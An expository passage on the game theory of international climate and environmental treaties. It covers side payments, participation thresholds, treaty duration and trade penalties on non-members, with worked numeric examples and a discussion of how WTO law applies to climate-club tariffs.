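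### Unequal countries and side payments

Differences between countries do not by themselves enlarge a coalition. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and co-authors modeled two types of countries that differ in how much pollution harms them. Stable coalitions were very small, and they included only one type of country if the difference was large enough. Adding differences could even break up a treaty that identical countries would have kept.

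Side payments can change this by letting countries that benefit a lot pay those that benefit little. Suppose one rich country gains 10 from each unit of pollution removed anywhere, while nine poor countries gain nothing. Removing *q* units again costs *q*²/2. The rich country removes 10 units on its own. It can also pay each poor country 51 to remove 10 units, which costs the poor country 50 and is worth 100 to the rich one. All nine accept, and the total rises from 10 units to 100. A poor country that left would lose the payment of 51 and save only its cost of 50, since it gains nothing from the pollution others remove.

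A rich country's threat to stop paying a country that leaves is credible, because carrying it out saves the rich country money. Kerr, Lippert and Lou explain that in a repeated game, transfers make it easier to keep a country in compliance if low emissions cost it a lot or benefit it little. The country that pays can gain too, if its payments sustain low emissions in more places.

Transfers can also help when the other signatories keep to the treaty after one country leaves. In the three-country example, B and C would still stay in that case if A paid each 11 instead of 10. A would get 32, which is more than the 24 it would get by leaving.

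*Side payments* reports simulations in which one or two large emitters start a climate club and pay others to join. The club grows to cover a substantial share of global emissions if the worldwide benefits of cutting them are at least about three times the costs. Total payments range from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The club is larger if new members help pay, and somewhat smaller if the payments must meet standards of fairness.

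Payments on that scale would create a free-rider problem of their own, since each country that benefits would prefer others to pay. Harstad cites a finding by Hoel and Schneider that transfers can increase emissions. A country that expects to be paid for cutting emissions later has a reason not to cut them for free now.

Another difficulty is agreeing on how to divide the gains. Nordhaus gives an example with three regions, a surplus of 300 and a rule that any majority can adopt an agreement. The regions might begin with an equal split of 100 each. The first two could then replace it with a split of 110 for each of them and 80 for the third. But the third could then propose 115 for the first, 95 for the second and 90 for itself, which gives both the first and third more than they had.

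No division of the surplus of 300 is stable, because any two regions can redistribute all of it. A stable division would have to give every pair the full 300, which is impossible. Nordhaus calls this instability the stab-in-the-back syndrome.

Nordhaus's example and Chander and Tulkens's model reach different results because their rules differ. In the model, a pair of countries that breaks away gets only what it can produce without the third, while in the example a pair can keep the gains from three-way cooperation and change who receives them. Requiring unanimous consent to any new division of the gains would remove that option, although each country could then hold out for a larger share.

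Nordhaus sees the same instability in the national emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because a looser target for one country means a tighter one for another. A common carbon price leaves less to bargain over. Members therefore do not share gains under Nordhaus's own proposal, although it allows an exemption for poor countries.

### Shorter treaties as a threat

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models countries that choose both how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. If a treaty could specify both, only two or three countries would join. Much larger coalitions become possible when the treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each country.

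The reason is a hold-up problem. A country with a lot of green technology can cut emissions cheaply, so negotiators will ask it to accept a stricter limit in the next treaty. Countries expect this, so they invest little in the technology when negotiations are close. A long treaty avoids the problem by postponing the next negotiation.

Suppose a country expected to join stays out. The others can sign a long-term treaty without it, or a short-term one that gives it another chance to join. If they choose the short-term treaty, investment falls in every country and emissions are higher later, which also hurts the country that stayed out.

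This threat works only if the other countries care enough about one missing member to accept lower investment while they wait, and if the lost investment hurts the missing country enough to make it join. The first condition fails in a very large coalition, because one more member makes too little difference.

Harstad gives a formula for each condition, and the table applies the formulas to governments that value the next period 90 percent as much as the present one. The cost ratio compares how steeply costs rise when a country builds more green technology with how steeply they rise when it uses less energy.

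| Cost ratio | Largest coalition that would use the threat | Largest coalition in which the threat deters free-riding | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | No limit | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 40 | 21 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 80 | 3 | 3 |

The largest coalitions form when green technology has an intermediate cost. If it is cheap, countries rely on it so heavily that a large coalition would not sacrifice investment by signing a short treaty to bring back one member. If it is expensive, countries would build little of it anyway, so a short treaty would be a weak punishment. Battaglini and Harstad show that even the fully efficient outcome is possible under some conditions.

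Eichner and Kollenbach question how often those conditions hold. They add a second clean technology that countries can deploy more quickly. Countries don't underinvest in the quick technology, so if it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and the large coalition disappears. Harstad also cites work by Helm and Schmidt in which participation can be low if countries invest before deciding whether to join.

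The threat also depends on keeping investment out of the treaty. If the remaining countries could write investment targets into a short treaty, they would want to do so, and staying out would become attractive again. Battaglini and Harstad argue that real environmental treaties generally leave investment out.

Kováč and Schmidt predict large coalitions without a hold-up problem. In their model, countries dissatisfied with the turnout can postpone the treaty and negotiate again, so a country that stays out may face a period with no treaty. In one ten-country example, six to eight countries join, compared with two or three when there is only one chance to negotiate. But Harstad notes that this result holds only if the remaining countries cannot sign a one-period treaty while they wait. If they could, a country that stayed out would still benefit from their efforts in the meantime.

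## How participation thresholds work in theory

Negotiators can also use a participation threshold to write the reaction to a refusal into the treaty itself. Under this clause, the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. If every country must ratify, a single refusal leaves all of them without a treaty, which is the kind of collapse that Chander and Tulkens had to assume.

Nearly all environmental treaties have a participation threshold. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites an analysis in which Rutz found that a negligible number lacked one.

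### How each ratifier becomes decisive

In the all-or-nothing example, ten countries each get 5 from doing nothing, and each action is worth 2 to every country. If six countries form a treaty and act, each member gets 6 × 2 = 12. Without a threshold the treaty would not last, because a member that left while the other five carried on would get 5 + 10 = 15. If the treaty requires six ratifications and one of the six countries refuses, nobody has to act and that country gets 5. Ratifying therefore leaves it 7 better off.

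The table shows what a country gets under two thresholds, depending on how many others ratify.

| Others that ratify | Threshold of six: ratify | Threshold of six: refuse | Threshold of ten: ratify | Threshold of ten: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 18 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 5 |

With a threshold of ten, a country that refuses to ratify ends up 15 worse off if the other nine ratify. Ratifying can never leave it worse off, since it has to act only if everyone does. The decision to join therefore becomes a coordination game. With a threshold of six, the decision is still partly a game of chicken, because the countries need six ratifications but each would rather be one of the four that stay out and get 17.

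The ten countries' payoffs total 50 without a treaty, 95 with the stable coalition of three, 140 with six members and 200 with all ten.

Membership stops at the threshold. A seventh country would get 14 by joining the six and 17 by staying out. Gerber and colleagues show that in games of this kind, either exactly the required number join or there is no treaty. The no-treaty outcome can persist because a country that expects too few others to ratify has nothing to gain by ratifying. But it has nothing to lose either, so Gerber and colleagues regard that outcome as fragile.

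*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) reaches a similar result when countries choose how much pollution to remove. Its treaty sets a minimum cut for each member, whereas members in the basic model maximize their joint payoff. If a country leaves, the others are still bound to the same minimum, so its exit goes unpunished. No treaty is stable without a participation threshold, even between two countries, but when there is a threshold, exactly as many countries join as it requires.

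A threshold cannot make countries accept a treaty that leaves them worse off than no treaty. In this model, a treaty can require each country to cut at most √(1 + *c*) times as much as it would alone, where *c* measures how steeply the cost of cutting rises compared with how steeply the benefit to each country falls. If *c* is 8, the limit is three times as much. With ten countries, the efficient cut is then about 1.7 times what each would make alone, so a threshold requiring all ten to join could support the efficient treaty.

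### How high to set the threshold

Ten would be the best threshold in the example if every government were sure to ratify whenever its ratification was decisive. But governments are less predictable, and a high threshold allows a single unexpected refusal to keep the treaty from taking effect. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) simulated this trade-off for a climate treaty whose potential members do not know how much the others would benefit. They found that the best ratification level is fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects.

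*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) solves a simpler version with two types of country. Both types suffer equally from global emissions, but one benefits more from its own emissions. If even that type would prefer no country emitting to every country emitting, the best threshold is full participation. If that type would never ratify, the best threshold is the lowest at which the willing countries still ratify.

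The same reasoning applies to the ten-country example. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of being unable to ratify, perhaps because its parliament refuses, and no government knows which others will be able to ratify.

| Threshold | Chance of entry into force if all willing countries ratify | Is ratifying worthwhile? | Expected gain for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 percent | Yes | 52 |
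| 9 | 74 percent | Yes | 105 |
| 8 | 93 percent | No | – |

Lowering the threshold from ten to nine doubles the expected gain. A willing country has a 39 percent chance of being decisive, in which case ratifying raises its payoff by 13. There is also a 39 percent chance that all nine others ratify, in which case ratifying lowers its payoff by 3. With a threshold of eight, the chance of being decisive falls to 17 percent and the chance of ratifying needlessly rises to 77 percent, so a willing country would do better to stay out. Nine is therefore the best threshold at which every willing country would ratify. Kohnz shows that a slightly lower threshold can do better still if willing countries sometimes stay out at random.

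The two studies disagree about how the best threshold depends on the number of countries. Kohnz finds that with more countries, the best threshold is a larger number of ratifications but a smaller share of the total. Kohnz reports that Black and colleagues found the best share to be fairly insensitive to the number of countries and to costs, but sensitive to how benefits are distributed. Kohnz attributes the differences to the assumption about how countries' types vary. If there are only two types, every willing country ratifies, but if types vary continuously, only countries above some cut-off do, and the cut-off changes with the other conditions. A negotiator would need to know a good deal about the other governments to use either result.

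Countries usually ratify one after another, so later governments can learn something about a treaty's chances of success from earlier decisions. Kohnz finds that the expected total payoff is lower if some countries will never ratify. Some willing countries refuse early on, hoping that enough others will ratify later to make the treaty work without them.

Countries also have to agree on the threshold. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this as a game in which countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The threshold can hold together a treaty that only some of the countries sign. This helps to explain why countries that do not intend to sign would still agree to the clause. In the example, an outsider gets 17 if six countries join and 11 if three do,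 so it too gains from a threshold of six.

Gerber and colleagues describe the choice of threshold in this model as a unanimous vote whose outcome depends on how payoffs vary with membership. In the all-or-nothing example, a country as likely as any other to end up outside would choose a threshold of ten, because the average payoff is 20 with ten members and 18.5 with nine. But a country sure to be the only outsider would prefer nine, which would give it 23. If the last few members added less to total benefits than it cost them to participate, even countries with equal chances of ending up outside would choose partial participation.

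In practice, countries do not have equal chances of free-riding. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may secure a rule that lets it free-ride. In the example, a powerful country could insist on a threshold of nine. The others would then get 18 each instead of 20, which they might accept if the alternative was no treaty. Delegates to climate negotiations seem to see the clause similarly. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements.

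### Would the ratifiers let the treaty lapse?

The examples so far assume that countries keep to the clause even when it hurts them. Suppose that nine countries have ratified a treaty that needs ten. Each gets 5 if they let it lapse and 18 if they go ahead without the tenth. If the tenth country expects them to go ahead, it can refuse to join and get 23. The same problem arises with a threshold of six, because five ratifiers would each get 10 by going ahead without the sixth.

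In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, concluded that the threat to do nothing if too few countries join a treaty is not credible in the vast majority of cases (*International Climate Change Agreements*).

Kohnz answers that the ratifiers might want to go ahead but be unable to stay together. Without a threshold, each of the nine would get 18 by staying but 21 by leaving if the other eight carried on. If cooperation then shrank to the stable coalition of three, the country that had refused would get 11, less than the 20 it would have got by ratifying. A threshold of ten can therefore deter refusal even if cooperation wouldn't collapse completely, as long as a failed treaty would leave no more than seven countries cooperating.

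But the nine could sign a new treaty with a threshold of nine, which would make each of them decisive again. The easier it is to replace a threshold with a lower one, the weaker the threshold is. Gerber and colleagues analyze a group of four whose threshold drops to three if the first attempt fails. Their payoffs have the same proportions as those in the all-or-nothing example. With the example's payoffs, each member of a treaty of four gets 8, while the only outsider to a treaty of three gets 11, so a country that expects to be that outsider will block the first attempt. One way of narrowing down the possible outcomes leaves only the treaty of three.

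Some large treaties can hold even when renegotiation is easy. If a country that refuses to join must stay out for good, and the others can always lower the threshold, treaties of three, six or nine members hold in the ten-country example, as they do with farsighted countries. But the ninth member has only a small incentive to join, since it would get 18 by joining and 17 by refusing.

A second weakness appears after the treaty has entered into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end because its membership later falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the text provides otherwise. A country could therefore ratify as the sixth member, give notice of withdrawal, and get 15 while the other five continued to comply. This problem does not arise in most models because countries decide only once. Negotiators could have the treaty end if withdrawals take membership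 below the threshold, or they could make leaving costly. Grabisch and colleagues find that a cost of exit can enlarge the stable coalition. In the example, leaving the six-member treaty would have to cost a country at least 3.

### Who stays out and who holds out

A threshold of six sets how many of the ten countries must join, but not which ones. There are 210 ways to choose six countries from ten, and each country prefers the ones that leave it out. If five countries refuse to join, each hoping to get 17, the treaty fails and all ten get 5. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) describes a threshold as turning a public-good game with one inefficient outcome into a coordination game that also has better ones. The threshold alone does not ensure that countries reach a better outcome.

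If ten countries decide in a known order whether to join a treaty that needs six members, and all are able to ratify, the first four will refuse because each can see that enough countries remain to meet the threshold. The last six must then ratify or lose the treaty. In reality no one fixes the order, so governments would have reason to commit publicly to staying out before others do. Differences between countries can make it easier to settle who joins. Brumme and Rübbelke (2023), in *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy*, note that those with the most to gain may ratify first.

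If a treaty requires all ten countries to ratify, none can stay out while the others go ahead, but each has a veto. Once nine have ratified, the tenth ratification is worth 15 to each of them, or 135 in total. The last country can ask for money, a weaker obligation or a concession on trade. It would also lose 15 by refusing to ratify, so the others might reject its demand. But they can't be sure how much it gains from the treaty, and a government that gains little has an incentive to wait. If several countries wait to be last, the treaty may be delayed or never enter into force.

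A lower threshold weakens this hold-out power because countries can replace one another. If eight have ratified and the treaty needs nine, neither of the remaining two can demand much for ratifying, since the other can take its place. But the one that is not needed can then free-ride, which leaves the world worse off by 15 in this example. Negotiators therefore have to weigh a possible free-rider against a possible hold-out, in addition to the risk that some country cannot ratify at all.

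Vetoes can also help keep reluctant countries in an agreement. In *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*, Macé and Treibich (2017) study how existing unions of countries should vote, rather than how agreements enter into force. They find that when membership is voluntary, voting rules should give extra weight to the countries with the least incentive to take part. If the union cannot enforce its decisions, giving some members a veto can make cooperation easier to sustain.

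### Thresholds that only provide assurance

Some countries are willing to act if enough others do, and mainly fear acting alone. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) starts from this problem and describes participation thresholds as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

Suppose ten countries are considering a technical standard that costs each adopter 4 and brings it 1 for every other country that adopts it, while outsiders get nothing. A country that adopts the standard alone loses 4, and it gains only if more than four others adopt it too. If a treaty requiring the standard takes effect only once six countries have ratified it, each ratifier is guaranteed a net gain of at least 1. The remaining four countries then want to join as well, and when all ten have joined, each gains 5.

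This kind of threshold avoids the credibility problem. If only three countries ratify, each would lose 2 by going ahead, so they would let the treaty lapse. The threshold can also be well below full participation, since no country gains by staying out once it has been met.

If a treaty's threshold prevents free-riding, exactly the required number of countries should join, whereas if it provides assurance, more should join. The IPCC observes that the number of parties usually exceeds the minimum. It takes this as further evidence that thresholds do not deter free-riding, and suggests that they may coordinate countries instead. However, extra members are weak evidence of successful coordination, because a treaty that requires little of its members attracts them too.

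Brumme and Rübbelke's model contains both problems. They assume that cutting emissions has no climate benefit unless enough countries do it, so the threshold comes from the climate problem as well as from the treaty. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 5 and at least two countries must act to have any effect. If enough countries act, each of them brings every country a benefit of 3. Two countries that act together get 6 − 5 = 1 each, while one that acts alone loses 5. If there are only two countries, each will act if it thinks the other is more than 83 percent likely to act.

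If any country that cuts emissions also gains a local side benefit of 1, such as cleaner air, the confidence that each country needs falls to 67 percent. Side benefits can therefore make it easier to reach a threshold, but they don't necessarily bring in anyone else. A third country, with the first two already acting, would gain 3 + 1 by acting, which is less than the cost of 5, so it stays out. Brumme and Rübbelke show that an additional benefit reserved for members, such as shared technology, can bring it in. Here, that benefit would have to be worth more than 1.

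### Counting countries or emissions

The example has ten equal countries, so a threshold of six countries is also a threshold of 60 percent of emissions. With unequal countries, the two can differ greatly. Suppose one country produces 35 percent of emissions, another 20, a third 10, and the other seven 5 each. Six of the seven smallest could bring a treaty into force under a six-country rule, although they produce only 30 percent of emissions.

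A threshold of 55 percent of emissions would prevent this, but the two largest emitters could meet it by themselves. The other eight could then stay out without fear of stopping the treaty. Negotiators can reduce both problems by requiring both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions. A treaty can also name countries that must ratify, as the whaling convention did.

Weighted thresholds give some countries more power to block a treaty than others. A country has a veto if the threshold can't be met without it. In the ten-country example, the threshold is 55 percent of emissions and no country emits more than 45 percent, so none has a veto at first. But if the largest emitter, with 35 percent, stays out, the others can't reach 55 percent without the country that emits 20 percent. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by 55 countries,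 including industrialized countries that produced 55 percent of that group's emissions. *Forging a More Effective Global Climate Treaty* describes how Russia's ratification allowed the protocol to enter into force without the United States.

The same arithmetic applies to a threshold based on shares of production or technical capacity. If one country has 35 percent of the capacity, any threshold above 65 percent gives it a veto. A lower threshold lets the treaty take effect without that country, but may leave the others bound while the largest producer is not.

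## How penalties on outsiders change the decision to join

Under a participation threshold, the penalty for refusing to join is that the treaty may not take effect, which also hurts every country that wanted it. A club can instead direct its penalty at the countries that stay out. For climate change, the penalty economists have studied most is a tariff on outsiders' exports.

### Why the penalty comes from trade

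Nordhaus distinguishes between internal and external penalties. An internal penalty uses only the choices already in the game. For example, if one country emits too much, the others emit more in response. An external penalty changes the payoffs by drawing on another part of the countries' relations. For instance, members of a whaling treaty could put a duty on related products from a country that refused to cooperate. This would let them punish the country without killing more whales themselves.

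Trade is well suited to penalizing outsiders because countries would lose a lot without it. It also takes place between pairs of countries, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, so either side can respond directly to the other's tariff. A country can't aim extra emissions at a single offender in this way, because emissions harm every country.

A small tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it, if they buy enough to affect the price. Suppose a group of countries puts a $400 tariff on imported cars that cost $20,000, and foreign carmakers lower their price to $19,800 to limit the fall in sales. Buyers then pay $20,200, or $200 more than before, but their governments collect $400. The importing countries therefore gain $200 on each car they still import, at the foreign carmakers' expense.

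But they also lose the benefit of the cars that buyers no longer import. That loss grows faster than the tariff, so the net gain peaks at a rate called the optimal tariff and then declines. Below that rate, the threat of a tariff is easy to believe because members gain from imposing it. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* finds that the border taxes that best serve a single country combine this price effect with a charge for carbon content. When a club uses the same taxes as penalties, they transfer as much as possible from free-riders to members.

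### Tariffs, bans and benefits for members

Nordhaus proposes a uniform tariff, which charges the same percentage on everything that members import from outsiders. A carbon duty, the more common proposal, depends on the emissions from making each product. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a ton of steel whose production emitted two tons of carbon dioxide would incur a duty of $50.

Carbon duties mainly protect domestic producers and limit leakage, the shift of emissions to countries with weaker rules. Nordhaus argues that they do little to attract members, because they apply only to emissions from making traded goods. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on that electricity would have little effect. Nordhaus proposes taxing all of outsiders' exports because all their emissions harm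 other countries.

The European Union began to apply a carbon duty in 2026. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, acknowledge that the duty reduces carbon leakage but cite modelling in which it is too weak to make other countries cut their emissions.

A ban on trade with outsiders is a harsher penalty. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a participation threshold. Members then never have to restrict trade, because every country joins. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer includes such a ban.

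Bans may work less well when countries differ. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffered from emissions. The threat of an embargo sometimes stabilized a global agreement that would otherwise have failed, but in other cases it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

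Members can also reserve a benefit for themselves, as a golf club does with its course. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* calls such benefits club goods and investigates whether the trade provisions of existing environmental treaties supply them. Mavroidis and Tarr propose a club with a fund that would help developing countries reach net-zero emissions, but only if they join. Members could also lower tariffs among themselves, which would be less controversial than raising tariffs on outsiders. But Barrett and Dannenberg note that tariffs are already low, so countries have less to gain from further cuts than to lose from increases.

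Rewards also differ from penalties because a club has to deliver them when countries join. In the all-or-nothing example, acting leaves a country 3 worse off, so a club of ten would have to give its members benefits worth at least 30 in total. If a penalty brings in all ten countries, nobody ever has to impose it. In the 1990s, the secretariat of the GATT, the main agreement on trade in goods, recommended "carrots" over "sticks" for drawing countries into environmental treaties. Chang (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Trade Measures to Protect the Global Environment*, defended sticks, arguing that they encourage more restraint. The prospect of a reward can lead countries to delay restraint, as with side payments.

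### Linking trade to the public good

Barrett and Dannenberg's model shows when a tariff is enough to change a country's decision to join. It starts with trade alone, where each country decides whether to impose a tariff on each partner, and its payoff from each partner depends on both countries' choices.

| | Partner levies no tariff | Partner levies a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Country levies no tariff | *b* | *d* |
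| Country levies a tariff | *a* | *c* |

The payoffs rank *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*, which makes each pair's choice a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains by levying a tariff whatever its partner does, but both countries prefer free trade to a trade war. In the following example, *a* is 1.1, *b* is 1, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4.

A trade agreement resolves this dilemma because, unlike a climate treaty, it can exclude countries that don't join from its benefits, by offering free trade only to members. A member gets *b* from every other member, while a country outside gets *c* from every other country. A country therefore gains by joining once one other country has joined, and with ten countries, each gets 9 from trade instead of 4.5.

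Now suppose some countries form a club that makes free trade conditional on supplying the public good. Members supply it, trade freely with one another and levy a tariff on outsiders. Outsiders don't supply it, and they trade freely with one another. For the moment, assume they don't retaliate against the tariff.

Let α be the payoff from doing nothing and β the benefit of each action to every country, so α is 5 and β is 2 in the all-or-nothing example. If *k* other countries are members:

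- joining pays β(*k* + 1) + *bk* + *a*(N − *k* − 1);
- staying out pays α + β*k* + *dk* + *b*(N − *k* − 1).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from joining:

(*b* − *d*)*k* + (*a* − *b*)(N − *k* − 1) − (α − β).

The first term is the loss that a country avoids because the *k* members no longer tax its exports. The second is what it gains by taxing the exports of the remaining outsiders. The third is the cost of giving up its free ride. At the tipping point the gain is zero, so

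tipping point = [(α − β) − (*a* − *b*)(N − 1)] / [(*b* − *d*) − (*a* − *b*)].

With ten countries, α − β is 3, *a* − *b* is 0.1 and *b* − *d* is 0.6. The tipping point is (3 − 0.9)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 4.2. A country therefore does better by staying out if four others are members, and by joining if five are.

### Four possible games

Whether a tariff creates a tipping point depends on how α − β, what a country loses by giving up its free ride, compares with two other amounts. The first, (*a* − *b*)(N − 1), is what the first country to join would gain by taxing imports from all the others. The second, (*b* − *d*)(N − 1), is what the last country outside loses when all the others tax its exports. In the table, α − β is always 3.

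| *a* − *b* | *b* − *d* | Gain to the first member from its tariffs | Loss to the last outsider from others' tariffs | Game | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | Chicken | Four |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Coordination | None or all ten |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | Universal joining | All ten |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both amounts are below 3, so tariffs are too weak to attract anyone. In the chicken game, a country gains by joining while there are many outsiders to tax, but the gain shrinks as more countries join. By the formula, a country gains by joining only if the club has fewer than 3.75 members, so the club stops growing at four.

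This game requires that the country levying a tariff gain more than the target loses. That would be unusual, because a tariff normally prevents some worthwhile trade and so lowers the two countries' combined payoff.

In the coordination game, each player wants to join only if enough others do. In the last game, which Barrett and Dannenberg call a cooperation game, each player does better by joining, whatever the others do.

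Full membership is possible in both of the last two games but assured only in the last. Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find stable clubs. Barrett and Dannenberg object that we can't tell from his results which of the two games produced them, so we can't tell whether real governments might get stuck without a club.

### When outsiders retaliate

When a member taxes an outsider's exports, the outsider has good reason to retaliate, because it gets 0.5 from that partner if it levies its own tariff and 0.4 if it does nothing. Retaliation eliminates the member's gain from the tariff, cutting its payoff from 1.1 to 0.5, half of what it got under free trade. The member still does better to keep its tariff than to drop it alone, so the two remain in a trade war.

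With retaliation, members and outsiders get *c* from each other:

- joining pays β(*k* + 1) + *bk* + *c*(N − *k* − 1);
- staying out pays α + β*k* + *ck* + *b*(N − *k* − 1).

The gain from joining is now

(*b* − *c*)[*k* − (N − *k* − 1)] − (α − β).

Setting this to zero and solving for *k* gives Barrett and Dannenberg's second formula:

tipping point = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/[2(*b* − *c*)].

In the example, *b* − *c* is 0.5, so the tipping point is 4.5 + 3/1, or 7.5. A country now needs eight other members before it gains by joining, compared with five if outsiders can't retaliate.

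| Other members | Join, no retaliation | Stay out, no retaliation | Join, with retaliation | Stay out, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 27.1 | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| 9 | 29.0 | 26.6 | 29.0 | 27.5 |

The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries because a member is in a trade war with every outsider, while an outsider is in one with every member. If the others are evenly divided, a country faces the same number of trade wars whether or not it joins, so joining brings no trade advantage and still costs 3. Each trade war costs 0.5, so a country joins only if doing so reduces its number of trade wars by at least six. The reduction is seven when eight others are members and one is not, but only five when seven are members and two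 are not.

Retaliation also reduces the four possible games to two. Joining is a coordination game if avoiding a trade war with all the others is worth more than a free ride, which means (*b* − *c*)(N − 1) exceeds α − β. Otherwise it is a prisoner's dilemma. Every chicken game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row of the earlier table, all ten countries would have joined whatever the others did. With retaliation, the tipping point in that row becomes 7.5 if *b* − *c* is 0.5, and nobody joins if *b* − *c* is 0.3.

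### Why starting a club is risky

In the example, every country gets 14 without a club, 5 from doing nothing and 9 from free trade. If all ten countries joined, each would get 29. But if only three join and the other seven retaliate, each member gets 11.5, less than it had before. The three would have got 15 each if they had acted on the shared problem without levying tariffs. For a small group, linking trade to the shared problem can therefore be worse than keeping the two separate.

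A government that has no idea what the others will do might give each of them a 50 percent chance of joining, and so expect 4.5 of the nine others to join on average. With retaliation, its average payoff would then be 3 higher if it stayed out than if it joined. It would prefer to join only if it thought each of the others was at least 83 percent likely to join, compared with 47 percent without retaliation. Game theorists call staying out risk-dominant here, meaning that it is the safer choice under this kind of uncertainty, even though all ten countries would be better off if they all joined.

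A participation threshold can remove this risk, as in the earlier example of a technical standard. If the treaty requires neither action nor tariffs until eight countries have ratified it, early ratifiers keep their 14. Once eight have ratified, the other two gain by joining, and all ten end up with 29. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, the published version of their study, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that a suitable threshold assures the good outcome when joining is a coordination game, but that countries linking the issues on their own can't count on it.

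A threshold of six would be too low. If only six countries ratified, each would get 19 but could get 21.5 by leaving, and the four outsiders would have no reason to join.

The threshold is needed only to start the club. Once the club has ten members, the tariffs keep them from leaving, because a country that left would see its payoff fall from 29 to 27.5. But the club will start only if enough governments recognize that ratifying is safe.

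### Could a treaty ban retaliation?

Nordhaus's club avoids the higher tipping point because the proposal includes "climate amendments" to trade law, which would authorize a uniform tariff on countries outside the climate treaty and prohibit those countries from retaliating. Nordhaus thinks it unwise to fit the tariff into existing rules, since doubts about its legitimacy would make it less durable. An explicit amendment would also mark climate change as an especially grave threat, so that countries didn't use the same kind of tariff for every worthy cause.

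In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett calls the assumption that countries can commit not to retaliate "implausible". A country refrains from levying tariffs because it expects others to do the same, but the club's members are already levying tariffs on outsiders. In the example, an outsider facing nine members gets 27.5 if it retaliates and 26.6 if it keeps its promise not to.

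One argument for Nordhaus's ban is that countries might accept it before they knew who would join, since all ten prefer 29 to 14 and the ban makes the better outcome easier to reach. But the promise to obey it would matter most for a government that had decided to stay out, and that government would have the strongest reason to break it. Barrett and Dannenberg's solution also requires countries to keep their word, since ratifiers must act and levy tariffs once the treaty is in force. They consider this a weaker assumption because, unlike Nordhaus's ban, it binds only countries that have chosen to join.

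The amendment would also face a participation problem. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, changes to the first two articles of the GATT, which cover equal treatment of trading partners and limits on tariffs, take effect only if every WTO member accepts them. Any member could therefore block the amendment, including countries that plan to stay outside the club.

Most other amendments that alter countries' rights need acceptance by two thirds of the members but bind only those that accept them, so a country could keep its right to retaliate by refusing. Three quarters of the members could then decide that any country that refuses may stay in the WTO only if the Ministerial Conference consents. That condition would itself be an external penalty.

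Three quarters of WTO members can also waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances. The waiver must have an end date, and members must review it annually if it lasts more than a year. Lydgate (2023), in *Climate Equivalence and International Trade*, sees little prospect of agreement on anything so divisive. Mavroidis and Tarr rule out an amendment for practical reasons. The WTO has adopted only two amendments, and each took about twenty years. The one on trade in goods let developing countries opt out of obligations they lacked the capacity to meet.

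### Are penalty tariffs legal under existing rules?

If WTO rules already allowed the club's tariffs, the rules would not need amending, and outsiders that retaliated would be breaking them. The main obstacle is Article I of the GATT, which requires a country that gives one partner a trade advantage to give the same advantage to all WTO members. Lydgate considers it overwhelmingly likely that a club would breach this article if it exempted whole countries from carbon charges at the border.

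A breach can still be lawful under Article XX, which allows exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving exhaustible natural resources. These measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries. Lydgate thinks a flat-rate tariff would very probably fail this test. The tariff would charge a clean steel mill and a dirty one the same rate, which penalizes the cleaner producer and weakens the incentive to cut emissions.

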